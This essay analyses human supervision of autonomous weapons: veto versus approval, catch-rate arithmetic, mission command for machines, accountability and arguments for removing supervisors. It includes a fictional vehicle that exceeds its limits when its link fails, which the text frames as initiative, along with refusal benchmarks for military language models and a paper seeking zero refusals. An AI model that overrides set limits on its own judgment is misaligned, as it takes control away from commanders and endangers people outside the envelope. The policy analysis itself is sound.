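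Switching off the mode prevents the next launch, though it cannot undo the shot that revealed the problem and may not stop missiles already in flight. The supervisor does not have to identify each contact and needs only a reasonable suspicion that the system is going wrong. The ability to prevent further launches is most of what monitoring offers. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre Humans Out of the Loop*, Scharre relies on it to reject the argument that Aegis has already shown full automation to be acceptable. He imagines a crew that sets the ship to Auto-Special, turns it toward enemy territory and gets off. He considers the risk vastly greater than with a crew aboard to supervise the system and turn it off. On the abandoned ship, a fault could keep causing launches until the magazines were empty.

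Switching the weapon off leaves the ship without its automatic defence, perhaps in the middle of an attack. An Aegis crew can keep some protection by moving to a setting that requires a person to fire, but in a saturation attack that may be little better than having no defence.

### What happens when the supervisor says nothing

If the human does not respond, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, but a weapon subject only to a veto fires. The following figures are invented to show how much this matters and are not estimates for any real weapon.

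Suppose a ship's system selects 100 contacts to engage, and 5 of them are friendly or civilian aircraft. The overloaded supervisor doesn't respond to 40 contacts but judges the other 60 perfectly. If the unanswered contacts are spread evenly, they include 38 real threats and 2 of the 5 friendly or civilian aircraft.

| | Approval required | Veto available |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong engagements | 0 | 2 |
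| Real threats not engaged | 38 | 0 |

The supervisor is equally attentive in both columns. Few captains would choose the left-hand column far out at sea, with missiles arriving from several directions. Near an airport in a tense peace, far more of the machine's choices might be wrong. If half were wrong, the same 40 cases where the supervisor doesn't respond would lead to 20 wrong engagements under a veto and still none under approval.

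In general, if a share *p* of the machine's choices is wrong and the supervisor stops a share *v* of those in time (the catch rate), the share of proposed engagements that are wrong and go ahead is *p*(1 − *v*). A supervisor will also block some correct engagements, so the next table adds *u*, the share of correct choices that the supervisor blocks. It again assumes 100 proposed engagements and *p* = 5%.

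| Supervisor | *v* | *u* | Wrong engagements | Real threats vetoed by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Reluctant to intervene | 0.4 | 1% | 3 | 0.95 |
| Quick to intervene | 0.9 | 10% | 0.5 | 9.5 |

Replacing the reluctant supervisor with the quick one prevents 2.5 wrong engagements but leaves 8.55 more real threats unanswered. This is worthwhile only if a wrong engagement is at least 3.4 times as bad as an unanswered threat. A wrong engagement might well be that much worse if the target is an airliner and the ship has other defences. A clearer display or better information about friendly aircraft could raise *v* without raising *u*, but urging supervisors to be more suspicious will probably raise both.

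The formula treats each engagement separately, so it leaves out the benefit of switching off the automatic mode. Suppose all five mistakes have one cause, such as a squadron whose identification codes have expired. A supervisor who misses the first mistake but then stops the system can correct the codes and restart it, and the ship makes one wrong engagement instead of five. If the mistakes have unrelated causes, no single correction will prevent the other four, and the supervisor can prevent them only by catching them one at a time or leaving the automatic mode off.

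### Time, noticing and acting

To catch a wrong engagement, the supervisor must have enough time, notice the mistake and then act on it. The catch rate is therefore the product of three shares:

*v* = *t* × *n* × *a*

Here *t* is the share of wrong choices that leave enough time for a veto, *n* is the share of those that the supervisor notices, and *a* is the share of the noticed ones that the supervisor stops. Suppose that out of 100 wrong choices, 80 leave enough time for a veto, and the supervisor notices 50 of those and stops 40. The catch rate is 0.4, even though each of the three shares is above 0.6.

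The catch rate is the product of the three shares, so it cannot exceed the smallest one. If faster missiles reduce *t* from 0.8 to 0.3, the same supervisor catches 15 mistakes in 100, and a flawless one would catch only 30. A catch rate of 0.9 requires each share to be at least 0.9, and about 0.97 if all three are equal.

The losses also have different remedies. A radar that detects contacts earlier, or an interceptor that can be aborted, gives the supervisor more time but does not help them stay attentive after hours of routine. A warning on the screen may help the supervisor notice a mistake, but it will not help much if they assume the computer is more likely to be right or fear leaving the ship undefended.

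### Hypersonic missiles

Hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre within the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, put the most pressure on *t*. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) examines whether human-on-the-loop control is the right response to them. NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre published the article, which was written by staff of Monterey Technologies, a contractor that specialises in how people work with machines. Cowen and Williams use the loop terms in an unusual way. A human on the loop controls only the planning of what the automation will do, which is closer to an engagement envelope. A human in the loop can start or stop the automation, which would include a gunner with a stop button.

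Cowen and Williams distinguish "management by consent", in which a person must approve an action, from "management by exception", in which a person may only object. Cummings and colleagues use the same terms for the Patriot missile system's semi-automatic and automatic modes, respectively. Cowen and Williams prefer consent because having to approve actions keeps operators engaged and makes them less likely to defer to the machine. They would allow management by exception when the available time is close to zero. They also want a human in the loop during testing, training and early service, and they see on-the-loop control as a cautious step before anything more autonomous.

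They worry most about brittle automation, which compensates for a growing problem until it suddenly fails. Their example is an unmanned boat with seaweed around its propeller. The software adds engine power to hold position, and everything seems normal until the engine reaches its limit. They recommend that the system alert its operator early that it is compensating, and show how fast the problem is growing, while reducing the automation in stages. The machine would then report trouble somewhat as a human subordinate does, at least for faults that its sensors can measure.

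The article does not fully answer the question in its title. Cowen and Williams do not say how many seconds count as close to zero, and their exception would apply most often in defence against hypersonic missiles. They propose to run experiments but report no results. Their preference for consent is easier to follow when a commander is launching a hypersonic missile, because an attacker can usually choose when to fire.

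The Centre returned to the subject with two serving officers, one a former Patriot unit commander. Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson (2025), in *An Operator's View on the Hypersonic Threat*, write that operators have "mere seconds" to verify, identify, prioritise, decide and engage. In that time they must work out whether the missile threatens any site on the list of defended sites, whether it might carry a nuclear warhead, which interceptors could reach it and how many to fire. Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson want AI to combine the sensor data, assess the threat and present clear options to a human decision maker. They mention both in-the-loop and on-the-loop control without choosing between them. They also conclude that hypersonic weapons shorten decisions "beyond human limits", which is hard to reconcile with leaving the choice to a person at the console.

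A hypersonic missile's speed also makes one part of the operator's task easier. Apart from objects returning from space, almost nothing except a missile or rocket flies that fast, so a system that measures speed correctly is unlikely to mistake an airliner or a friendly fighter for a hypersonic missile. *p* should therefore be low, and the operator would have few mistakes to veto. Most of those would be interceptors wasted on false radar tracks or on missiles heading for empty ground. Commanders could also decide some questions before an attack, such as which sites to defend and how many interceptors to fire at each missile, so that the operator would only have to decide whether the track on the screen is real.

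## Giving the machine a mission and holding the commander answerable

A commander can veto an attack only with a working communications link and a few seconds to spare. Armies have always sent some people to fight without either, and have still regarded their commanders as being in charge. The proposal to give a machine a mission extends this practice. Its defenders argue that command never meant approving each shot, and that a commander who states a purpose, sets limits and answers for the result keeps as much authority over a machine as over a lieutenant.

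### Mission command among people

Mission command grew out of reforms in the Prussian army after Napoleon defeated it at Jena. The reformers had realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the manual for the American version, gives two reasons for leaving decisions to subordinates. One person wouldn't know enough to make every important decision in combat and couldn't keep up with the number of them.

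The manual lists seven principles. The first is competence, because commanders can safely delegate only to people who know their job. Commanders and subordinates also need mutual trust, which grows out of shared experience, and a shared understanding of the problem. The commander's intent briefly states the operation's purpose and the conditions that should exist when it ends. Mission orders specify what subordinates should achieve but not how. Subordinates must show disciplined initiative, which means following the plan until it no longer suits the situation and then acting on the intent. Everyone accepts some risk, because waiting for certainty can also be dangerous.

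One of the Army's models is a letter from General Ulysses Grant to General William Sherman in 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant asked Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources as much as he could. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see a plan. In his reply, Sherman promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant, which showed that he understood how his campaign served the wider one.

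Soldiers who cannot reach their commander have a duty to depart from orders that no longer fit, provided they stay within the commander's intent. When high winds scattered American paratroopers over Sicily in 1943, small groups attacked anything nearby that looked German or Italian, and German reports put their numbers at up to ten times the true figure. The Army presents this as a success, but a machine ordered to attack anything nearby that looked like the enemy would be much like LOCAAS, the search weapon that the Pentagon declined to field.

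Under the doctrine, commanders also keep some decisions for themselves and continue to supervise the ones they delegate. The factors they weigh in deciding how tightly to control a unit include its training, their trust in it, and how legally or ethically ambiguous the situation is. Where possible, subordinates should announce what they intend to do before they do it, as under the Navy's command by negation.

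Practice often falls short of this. While the Army was revising the manual, General Stephen Townsend said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to an article from Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia. A fair test would therefore compare machines with how lieutenants actually perform, not with how the manual says they should.

### Extending it to machines

The argument by analogy has four steps:

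1. Commanders delegate decisions to kill to subordinates whom they cannot watch.
2. They keep their authority because they choose the subordinate, set the purpose and the limits, and remain responsible for the result.
3. Commanders can do all of this with a machine.
4. They can therefore delegate such decisions to a machine and keep the same authority.

Commanders do delegate in this way. People disagree about whether it is enough to choose, instruct and answer for a subordinate, or whether delegation also relies on the subordinate's own qualities, such as common sense and a conscience.

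*Machines Under Command*, an essay in the conservative US magazine The American Mind, compares authority over autonomous weapons to the weapons control statuses that air defence crews use every day. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at targets they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. The essay would permit the two looser statuses for an autonomous weapon attacking warships in the Taiwan Strait, in a declared conflict zone with little civilian traffic, but would require weapons hold in central Tehran. A commander who declared weapons free would be answerable for the consequences, whether people or machines did the shooting.

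This would attach a familiar name and an identifiable owner to each decision. But a status only sets how much discretion a crew has, and the crew must still supply the judgment. People under weapons free can still decline to fire at something that looks odd. Under weapons tight, somebody has to identify the target as hostile, and with an autonomous weapon the machine does that. The essay addresses this by allowing the looser statuses only where identification is easy. That makes its argument a version of the one for envelopes, which is strong at sea but weak in towns.

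Joey Gagnard, a columnist, argues in The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology* that commanders can delegate control to a machine while keeping command. Command consists of authority, responsibility and decision-making. In a major war with no civilians present, the order might be as short as "Identify and destroy targets" in a defined area. Such an order clearly leaves the commander with authority and responsibility, but with much less of the decision-making.

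### Replacing control with command

The fullest version of the analogy is in *Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction*, by four researchers in Australia (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). They want to replace the standard of meaningful human control, which they understand as direct oversight by a person who can intervene. They think such oversight defeats the purpose of autonomy because it gives up the machine's speed and depends on a constant radio link that an enemy can jam. Devitt used the term "meaningful human command" earlier, but for a commander who approves a set of bounded actions in advance, whereas Hepworth and colleagues want the commander to delegate authority within an intent and let the machine work out the actions.

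They illustrate the idea with a fictional story about an unmanned ground vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle proposes three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly under trees. The commander orders it to put concealment before speed, to report at once if its exposure rises above normal limits, and to send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. Dust on the trail then slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3 percent, so it carries on and reports the change. Later a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the request doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander finds out partway through and approves.

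Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, and for an ambulance it seems right. A weapon would be doing the equivalent if it fired at something outside its limits because it calculated that the commander would have wanted it to. Army doctrine calls for lieutenants to make this kind of judgment, but an engagement envelope protects the people outside it only if the weapon cannot override it. Designers who want both initiative and firm limits must decide which takes priority when the link fails. The Department of Defense has in effect chosen the limits, since it requires weapons to break off or ask for new input.

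The paper also revises an earlier assessment by the security scholar Robert Bunker of which principles a machine can satisfy. In a 2020 study for the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), Bunker pointed out that the theorists of mission command had only humans in mind, and that machines do not understand honour, integrity or self-sacrifice.

| Principle | Can a machine satisfy it? Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
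|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as a working model of the mission |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Four answers have become more favourable, but the evidence for the change is thin. Hepworth and colleagues cite recent progress in AI, yet they argue mostly from the ambulance story, in which the vehicle understands the commander because they wrote it that way. They also acknowledge that researchers have measured only the human side of shared understanding, and that nobody has even defined the machine's side. Their "yes" on risk acceptance is true in the sense that a machine can calculate risks and act on them. But in the story the wounded soldier bears the risk, whereas a lieutenant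 who accepts a risk usually shares it.

### Writing intent into software

A machine can follow an intent only if someone or something translates it into terms the machine can use. In *Commander's Intent for Machines*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, Matthew Corbett proposes that AI do the translating. Drones would receive the desired end state and key tasks, and software would turn these into machine-readable tasks that the drones could pursue even after jamming cut them off. The Pentagon is working on something similar and wants an "orchestrator" that takes plain-language orders stating effects, constraints, timing and priorities, according to Maritime Magazines' *Team Players*. With such a system, even when an order is clear to the commander, what the machines do depends on how the software translates it.

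Two researchers at the US National Defense University would have people do more of the work of translating a commander's intent for the machine. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, outlined a model called Synthesized Command and Control, with human checkpoints when a situation escalates, transparent outputs and logs that others can audit. They developed the model in *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, where they argue that approval of the final strike comes too late, because by then algorithms have positioned forces and ranked targets, and the person sees only the options that are left. They would instead express the commander's intent as constraints and weights that shape everything the system does.

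Their mathematics resembles an audio filter. *A*(*f*) describes the system's behaviour by frequency. Low frequencies stand for what changes slowly, such as the mission and the rules of engagement, and high frequencies for quick reactions to events. A weighting function *W*(*f*) strengthens or weakens each part, giving the behaviour that results:

*S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) × *A*(*f*)

For a ship's gun, the order to protect the convoy would be at the low end and the response to a new radar contact at the high end. A captain might give fast reactions a weight of 1 during a saturation attack and 0.2 in a crowded strait.

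However, frequency measures how quickly behaviour changes, not whether it is right. Firing at a missile and firing at an airliner are equally fast reactions, so a low weight suppresses both and a high weight permits both. The model relies on its constraints to distinguish the two, but it is still a sketch. Annett and Giordano describe the constraints only in general terms, and they use *S*(*f*) for the resulting behaviour in their text but for supervisory constraints in their diagram.

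Giving the system weights does avoid one weakness of the analogy. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, an earlier essay from the same institute, the Institute for National Strategic Studies, concluded that such systems cannot yet interpret intent accurately. A system that receives weights does not have to, because people have interpreted the intent for it. But the people who choose the weights then hold much of the authority, as the designers of Patriot's modes did. A commander who cannot tell what a weight of 0.2 will do in a given strait has delegated authority to the engineers as well as to the machine.

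### Control as what a responsible commander needs

Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, would keep the phrase "meaningful human control" but define it as whatever a commander needs to command responsibly. *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) bases this definition on the observation that commanders have never controlled each engagement, though the law holds them responsible for their forces. For an autonomous weapon, Miller thinks commanders must be able to understand what it can and can't do, explain this to their forces, limit at least when and where it operates, and investigate effectively when it does something unexpected.

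Miller applies this to an imaginary anti-tank weapon that mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. The commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns when traffic is light, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. That would free her helicopters for the towns, where pilots are better at telling fighters from civilians. Closer to the towns, she would also need no-fire areas around hospitals and religious buildings. If the weapon still could not distinguish tanks from other vehicles there, a person would have to supervise it, and the commander would have to decide beforehand whether it should stop attacking if jamming cut the supervisor's link to it.

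Miller uses the analogy more carefully than most, because the amount of freedom a machine gets depends on its measured error rate. The requirement to investigate is also demanding. Miller concludes that if nobody can find out why the software chose a target, commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

Miller is less convincing on mistakes that nobody could have foreseen. A commander who took every reasonable precaution may not be to blame for such a mistake, but Miller argues that this can happen only the first time, since the commander must then investigate and prevent a repetition. That works for a single fault, but software that has learned from data can fail in many unrelated ways, and the commander might be blameless the first time each one occurs. A fault in shared software could also appear in a hundred weapons before any investigation has begun.

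### An order and its purpose

Suppose a company commander gives a platoon this order: until 18:00, destroy any armoured vehicle that crosses the bridge from the east, so that the field hospital on the west bank has time to leave. Jamming then cuts the radio. At 16:40, four enemy armoured vehicles drive onto the bridge. The soldiers inside are from a friendly company that the enemy surrounded the day before. They captured the vehicles and are bringing their wounded to the hospital.

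The platoon will fire if it follows the wording of the order but not if it follows the purpose, because the people in the vehicles need the hospital that the order was meant to protect. The lieutenant sees that the vehicles are moving slowly with their guns pointing backwards, and that one has a stretcher on its hull. She remembers that a company is missing. She holds fire and sends two soldiers forward to look.

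The commander might also make the wrong decision. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for human judgment while recalling a Ranger platoon twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan. As the title suggests, human judgment does not guarantee a good decision.

An armed machine at the bridge would fire if it had only the wording of the order. Adding its purpose may not help, because enemy armour heading for the hospital looks like the threat the machine is there to stop. To hold fire, the machine would have to detect the stretcher, connect it with the missing company and infer that this changes what the order requires. A large AI model might manage that, but with the link jammed the machine has only its onboard software, which may be much less capable.

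A designer could program the machine to refer any unusual contact to a human, but at the bridge nobody can answer. If it holds fire by default, the enemy can get tanks across by strapping stretchers to them, and if it fires by default, it kills the wounded. Like the lieutenant, it could send something forward to look, perhaps a small drone, but only if someone had provided one and thought of this use for it.

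At 17:20, the driver of the last hospital truck shouts that everyone is out. The order has served its purpose forty minutes early. The lieutenant can stop fighting for the bridge, or hold it if she thinks her commander's superiors still need it, since the Army expects subordinates to understand the intent two levels up. The machine will keep destroying vehicles until 18:00 unless its orders also end when the hospital has gone. A careful commander could easily have added that condition. A condition for the captured vehicles would have been harder to add, because the commander would have had to foresee them.

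### Testing in place of trust

C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019) reported that Ben Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, described mission command as "a management of trust" and asked whether algorithms could be reconciled with it. Soldiers need to trust their commander because they take more initiative when they expect support for honest mistakes. A machine doesn't need that encouragement, which makes part of the problem easier. Hepworth and colleagues are probably right that it can be enough for the commander to trust the machine.

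Defenders say testing can supply this confidence, and in some respects it is better than trust. Testers can put the same software through thousands of battles, reset its memory each time and then issue identical copies, which no army can do with a lieutenant.

But even flawless test results don't rule out errors. If a weapon makes no wrong engagements in *n* independent tests, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without an error, that limit is one in 1,000. The limit applies in war only if conditions resemble those of the tests, and the enemy will try to make them differ. The lieutenant's training also covers only some situations, but commanders trust her in others because she understands what the training was for. It is hard to test whether a machine understands this.

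### Refusing an order

Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, which protects civilians from bad commanders. Some AI models can do something similar. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment that tested eight language models on 322 requests designed to elicit violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the requests, and the best refused over 98 percent.

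Those requests were openly unlawful, but attacks are often unlawful because of facts missing from the order, and models have done worse in tests of such cases. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on 136 military scenarios, found that a model's readiness to refuse did not predict how lawfully it acted when it took part. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92 percent for legal compliance, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on field equipment, scored 31 percent. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran three older models through 90 simulated crises, and all three targeted civilian objects. Newer models may do better, and none of these tests involved a weapon. Still, the gap between large and small models matters for the machine at the bridge, which can use only the model it carries.

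A machine's owners can also remove its refusals whenever they want. Developers have an understandable reason to do so, since a soldier in danger may need a quick answer to a legitimate question. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) makes zero refusals the goal. An army could instead build in prohibitions that field commanders cannot change, such as a list of protected hospitals. These might well be more reliable than the courage of a frightened private, but they would not restrain whoever controls the list.

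### Answering for the result

Nobody can punish a machine, but defenders of this approach reply that this changes little because the commander was always responsible. Army doctrine supports them, since it lets commanders delegate authority but not responsibility. Correcting software can also do more than punishing a soldier, because the correction reaches every copy.

But the same doctrine makes subordinates accountable to their commanders for how they use their authority. The lieutenant at the bridge answers for her decision, and her commander answers for delegating it to her. If a machine replaces her, the commander still answers for delegating the decision, but no one answers for the decision itself. Hepworth and colleagues also envisage machines that divide a mission and pass the parts to other machines. The commander would then answer for orders that no person wrote. Annett and Giordano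 warn that as autonomy increases, responsibility may spread across everyone who designed, approved and used the system.

Commanders can also be answerable for a weapon without being able to control what it does, though they can decide not to use it. Holding them answerable therefore protects people mainly by changing what they do beforehand, and for that they need honest test results and the freedom to leave the weapon switched off. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 seems to recognise the difference between accountability and control. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum places accountability at every level of command and separately requires that people be able to monitor and correct AI systems.

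## The case that such supervision is not control, and the case that it is still too slow

Requiring that people be able to monitor and correct a weapon protects nobody if they can't do it in time. Two groups of critics think they can't in a fast fight. One group concludes that nobody really controls such a weapon. The other concludes that the human supervisor should be removed, because waiting for a person loses fights.

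### Out of the loop under another name

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, argued in 2012 that an on-the-loop weapon with only limited supervision is really out of the loop (cited in DiNapoli, *The End of the Loop*, 2026). C-RAM, an Army gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, may be an example. Its operator presses a button to authorise the gun to fire, but a former operator said the job comes close to the limits of human reaction.

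The argument has two premises. A person controls an attack only if they can understand it and stop it in time, and no supervisor can do both at machine speed. Defenders of engagement envelopes reject the first premise because they think the captain's decision in port was already a form of control. Defenders of the veto accept something like the first premise but dispute the second.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) supports the factual claim in its April 2026 report, arguing that automation bias, short decision windows and machine speed lead supervisors to approve recommendations without real review. ARI says an operator who cannot process and override a recommendation in the time available is only "witnessing an automated decision". Its main example is the Patriot batteries of 2003, where one operator had less than ten seconds to decide.

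ARI also doubts that supervisors can understand newer weapons. Aegis and Patriot follow if-then rules, so engineers can work out after an accident why the system fired. Machine-learning systems learn their rules from data, and in unfamiliar conditions they can give wrong answers with high confidence, leaving the supervisor without warning. The Pentagon's Maven software, which finds objects in images, was trained on pictures of the Middle East and was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added images from there. An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Researchers have put tape on a stop sign and made image-recognition software mistake it for a speed-limit sign.

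ARI wants to keep people involved because a human would see through such a trick. A person looking at the sign would, but a supervisor whose screen shows only the computer's label has no way to check that label.

An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), reaches a similar view using the example of a sentry gun that, once a commander switches it on, shoots at anything that moves in its area. The entry classes the gun as out of the loop, even though the commander's ability to switch it off might suggest it is on the loop, because it selects and engages targets by itself and people cannot monitor and react nearly as fast as it can. Phalanx and Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets, fall into the same class. The entry concludes that weapons on and out of the loop generally differ in degree, not in kind.

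One supervisor may stop 90 percent of wrong engagements and another 1 percent using the same button, so having a button doesn't seem to be enough for control. But if the difference is one of degree, weak supervision is still worth something. A commander who switches off a sentry gun may be too late to save the first person who walks past, but can still save everyone who would have come by in the next hour.

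### Four responses

Critics who agree that live supervision often gives humans no real control disagree about what to do. Human Rights Watch wants a ban, but the failure of supervision justifies one only if no other safeguard would work, such as limiting use to places without civilians or to a very narrow set of targets. *Warfare* recommends reasonable limits on use instead, partly because it is hard to regulate a technology that may look very different in five years.

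ARI wants stricter control and asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must respond without delay. The military would then have to justify removing a person from the decision rather than keeping one. Developers would also have to disclose, before winning a contract, the known ways a system fails and the uses it is not certified for.

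The five-second rule fits ARI's argument poorly. ARI calls the rule a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee of it, but also argues that with ten seconds or less, manual and automatic operation are practically the same. A weapon could therefore meet the rule while its operator merely watched. It is also unclear what happens if the operator doesn't respond within the five seconds. ARI describes semi-autonomous operation as the default, which suggests that the weapon would hold fire, but it also describes the five seconds as time to intervene if the machine is wrong, which suggests that the weapon would fire unless the operator stopped it.

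The exemption is awkward too, because Patriot, the source of ARI's main evidence, would probably qualify for it. The rule would mostly bind weapons that search for targets, such as drones looking for command posts. That may be the best thing about the rule, since a delay of a few seconds usually matters little for such weapons.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants to drop terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop". Like Deveraux, he objects that people can set the boundaries of a loop wherever they like. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The terms also don't require the human to do anything useful, so a person asleep at the switch still counts as in the loop.

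Describing human control in terms of loops also draws attention away from designers. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but federal accident investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

DiNapoli counts control as meaningful if a human can understand and shape the system's outcomes, whether as designer, operator or supervisor. In his view, less involvement at one stage requires more at another. He rejects any general requirement that people be able to intervene, partly because states already use weapons that don't allow it. He thinks people can control C-RAM even when it runs by itself, through the judgments that engineers put into its software. He shares the critics' complaint about nominal supervision, but instead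 of demanding better supervisors, he takes a position close to that of the defenders of envelopes.

DiNapoli thinks an operator has only the illusion of control if the developers don't understand how the system produces its results. But he allows that they can gain this understanding through extensive testing, much as Kepler knew how the planets move before Newton explained why. The comparison is weaker in war, because an enemy who discovers what fools a weapon will use it, and the tests may never have covered that trick.

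Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, objects to a different word, the "meaningful" in "meaningful human control". He considers it so vague that some people would apply it to an engineer who wrote part of the targeting code, and too passive because an officer can have a kill switch and never touch it. He proposes "mindful" control, which requires the user to be present, conscious and undistracted, and to recognise when tiredness, stress or bias is affecting their judgment. For example, a weapon's interface might make users confirm from another source that no civilians are nearby before they approve an attack.

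This standard excludes much of what DiNapoli accepts, since an engineer cannot be present at an attack years later. Holland Michel calls the standard measurable but proposes no way to measure it. A log can record that a gunner took four seconds to press a button, but not what the gunner was thinking.

He also argues that nobody can rush a mindful act, so his standard would slow decisions to use force. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, make a slower tempo their main aim. They find that when software only advises people, time pressure can still reduce a required human decision to a "procedural façade of control".

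Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two kinds of time pressure. Some is inherent, as when a nuclear missile will arrive less than thirty minutes after launch. If faster software gave leaders more time to think, they would have to spend some of it checking whether the software was right. Commanders create the other kind when they expect people to keep up with a machine, as Israeli officers reportedly did with AI-generated target lists in Gaza. Amoroso and colleagues want states to restrain the race to fight at AI speed, by treaty or, failing that, through national doctrine and military manuals.

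Their distinction also shows the limits of this remedy. A headquarters can tell its staff to approve fewer targets a day, although it may fear that a rival won't do the same. But a captain defending against an incoming missile has to respond in the time its speed allows.

### The case for removing the supervisor

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, argued the opposite at a defence forum in December 2023. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he said, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He said people could watch what the AI was doing, but would also lose if they tried to intervene. His argument rules out a human veto as well as human approval. Kendall still wanted people to be accountable, and told the same forum that laws apply to people and not to machines, as Defense One's *Humans must be accountable for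 AI in war, Air Force secretary says* (2023) reported. He was not asking to break a rule, since Pentagon policy has never required a human in the loop for lethal force (Breaking Defense, 2024).

Jamming strengthens the case, because it can disable a weapon that needs a distant person's approval. Harper (2026) reports in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'* that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expects autonomous systems to hunt American formations while enemies jam their communications. ARI considers jamming the strongest operational argument for removing people, but warns that nobody could then recall a weapon that had made a mistake.

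The delay depends on how people organise the supervision. In an invented example, 100 drones attack a base with one laser. The laser takes three seconds to destroy each drone, and the drones are in range for 60 seconds.

| Arrangement | Drones destroyed | Supervisor's workload |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 20 | None |
| A five-second veto window before each shot, with the laser idle | 7 | A new drone every 8 seconds |
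| Five-second veto windows that run while the laser fires at earlier drones | 18 | A new drone every 3 seconds |

Running the veto windows during earlier shots recovers most of the lost time, so a veto need not delay the defense as much as Kendall suggests. But the supervisor then has to judge a new drone every three seconds, sometimes with two windows open at once. Designers can reduce the delay only by demanding more of the supervisor's attention, which ARI thinks fails first. Most of the drones get through in every row, and a second laser would help the base far more than removing the supervisor.

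The contributor who set out the speed argument in The Cipher Brief in May 2026 also argues that having a human redo the machine's work defeats much of the purpose of using the machine, but that without this check, much of the purpose of having the human is lost. A reviewer who merely signs off slows the system without making it safer. For example, in one Microsoft program, Americans entered changes to Pentagon cloud systems on behalf of engineers in China, often without understanding them.

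The dilemma leaves out the possibility that the human checks something the machine does not. DiNapoli replies that a conductor does not have to play every instrument in the orchestra. Similarly, a gunner who knows that a friendly fighter is missing adds information without repeating the radar's work. The contributor partly agrees, granting that reviewers catch obvious errors of kinds that machines are bad at recognising, but says such errors are becoming rarer.

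The contributor also claims much less than Kendall. The argument covers only decisions in which speed is becoming the deciding factor, and people should still make most decisions in planning, intelligence and logistics. Militaries lack the evidence to trust most of the autonomous systems they are fielding or considering. The contributor also calls for different rules for actions that can often be undone, such as a bad software patch, and those that cannot, such as a lethal strike. The contributor does not consider it "serious" to choose either full autonomy or full human control everywhere.

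The best examples of weapons that should act alone are defensive. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave two in March 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. In the other, a laser shoots down drones attacking a base while the soldiers sleep. Michael wants the degree of autonomy to depend on the risk, which he considers low in the missile case because the interception happens in space and the target is attacking.

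Michael later described a harder version of the missile case. In June he told Senator Joni Ernst that a space-based interceptor might hit the missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. This would leave a person even less time to act, but it would also raise the risk, because the system would have to decide whether a rocket was an attack while it was still climbing, and firing on a test or a satellite launch could start a war.

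Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use the model in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that the leading AI systems were not reliable enough. Michael says the company offered exceptions for his original examples, the hypersonic missile and a drone swarm. He rejected that approach because he could not predict every use over the next twenty years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. ARI would also exempt such defences, so much of the argument is about how far the exceptions should extend.

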